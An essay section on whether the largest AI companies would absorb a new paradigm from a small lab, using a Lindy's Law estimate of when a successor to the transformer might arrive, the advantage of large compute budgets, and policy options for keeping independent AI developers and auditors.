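### How large companies could absorb a rival method

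A small laboratory that makes a breakthrough will not necessarily take the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that the largest AI companies will not risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. If that improvement stops, they will spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, then run the best one on the computing power they have built up. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but engineers spent most of that time scaling up, and that work would not have to be repeated for a successor.

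The post also estimates when a successor might appear, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will probably last about as long again. In one common form, the probability that it lasts at least t more years is

a/(a + t).

The transformer is nine years old. The formula gives it an even chance of lasting another nine years and a 25% chance of being displaced within three. It also gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, within about five years. The calculation is a useful reminder that a paradigm change could come soon, but the result depends on which event it counts from. The same post lists chain of thought as a landmark of 2024, and counting from then would give an even chance of a comparable advance within two years.

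Large companies' computing power also makes them more likely to absorb a new method. If the method needs 95 years on one gaming chip, a company with 10,000 chips can test it in days and try hundreds of variations before an inventor with one chip gets a first result. Even a very efficient algorithm would probably do more with more computing power. A small group would keep its advantage only if the method reached dangerous capability almost at once, or if nobody else learned how it worked.

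Large companies can learn about a new paradigm by reading its inventors' papers, hiring some of their staff or buying their start-up. LeCun published his architecture in 2022 and developed JEPA at Meta, so Meta already has much of the knowledge that AMI Labs depends on. LLMs might also help their owners find the next paradigm, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that some sceptics think current systems may be unable either to become AGI or to invent the design that could. If LLMs can invent that design, the companies with the best LLMs could be the first to adopt it.

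A large company might fail to absorb a start-up's method if the start-up kept it secret, or if training required something that money can't buy quickly, such as years of recordings from the start-up's own robots. The large company might also wait too long because it didn't want to disrupt a profitable product.

If the leading companies absorb new paradigms, the number of paradigms rises but the number of powerful developers does not. Governments would still have only a few companies to watch, and those that had signed an agreement could extend it to the new systems. But each company would become more powerful, because it could combine an LLM's knowledge with a planner's ability to act. The systems would also be less effective at checking each other than the number of designs suggests, because a company that owned both would probably train them on some of the same data, test them with the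 same staff and have the same commercial reason to overlook a fault in either.

Policy could keep some alternatives independent. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* examines how the private sector narrows AI research and suggests ways for governments to promote diversity through both supply and demand. For instance, a government could pay for research on other designs and buy a world-model checker for its own robots from a company that does not sell LLMs. Blocking takeovers would help less, since it would not stop a larger company from copying a published method. To act as a real check on the largest companies, an independent laboratory would also need enough computing power to test their systems, which at present it would probably have to rent from one of them.
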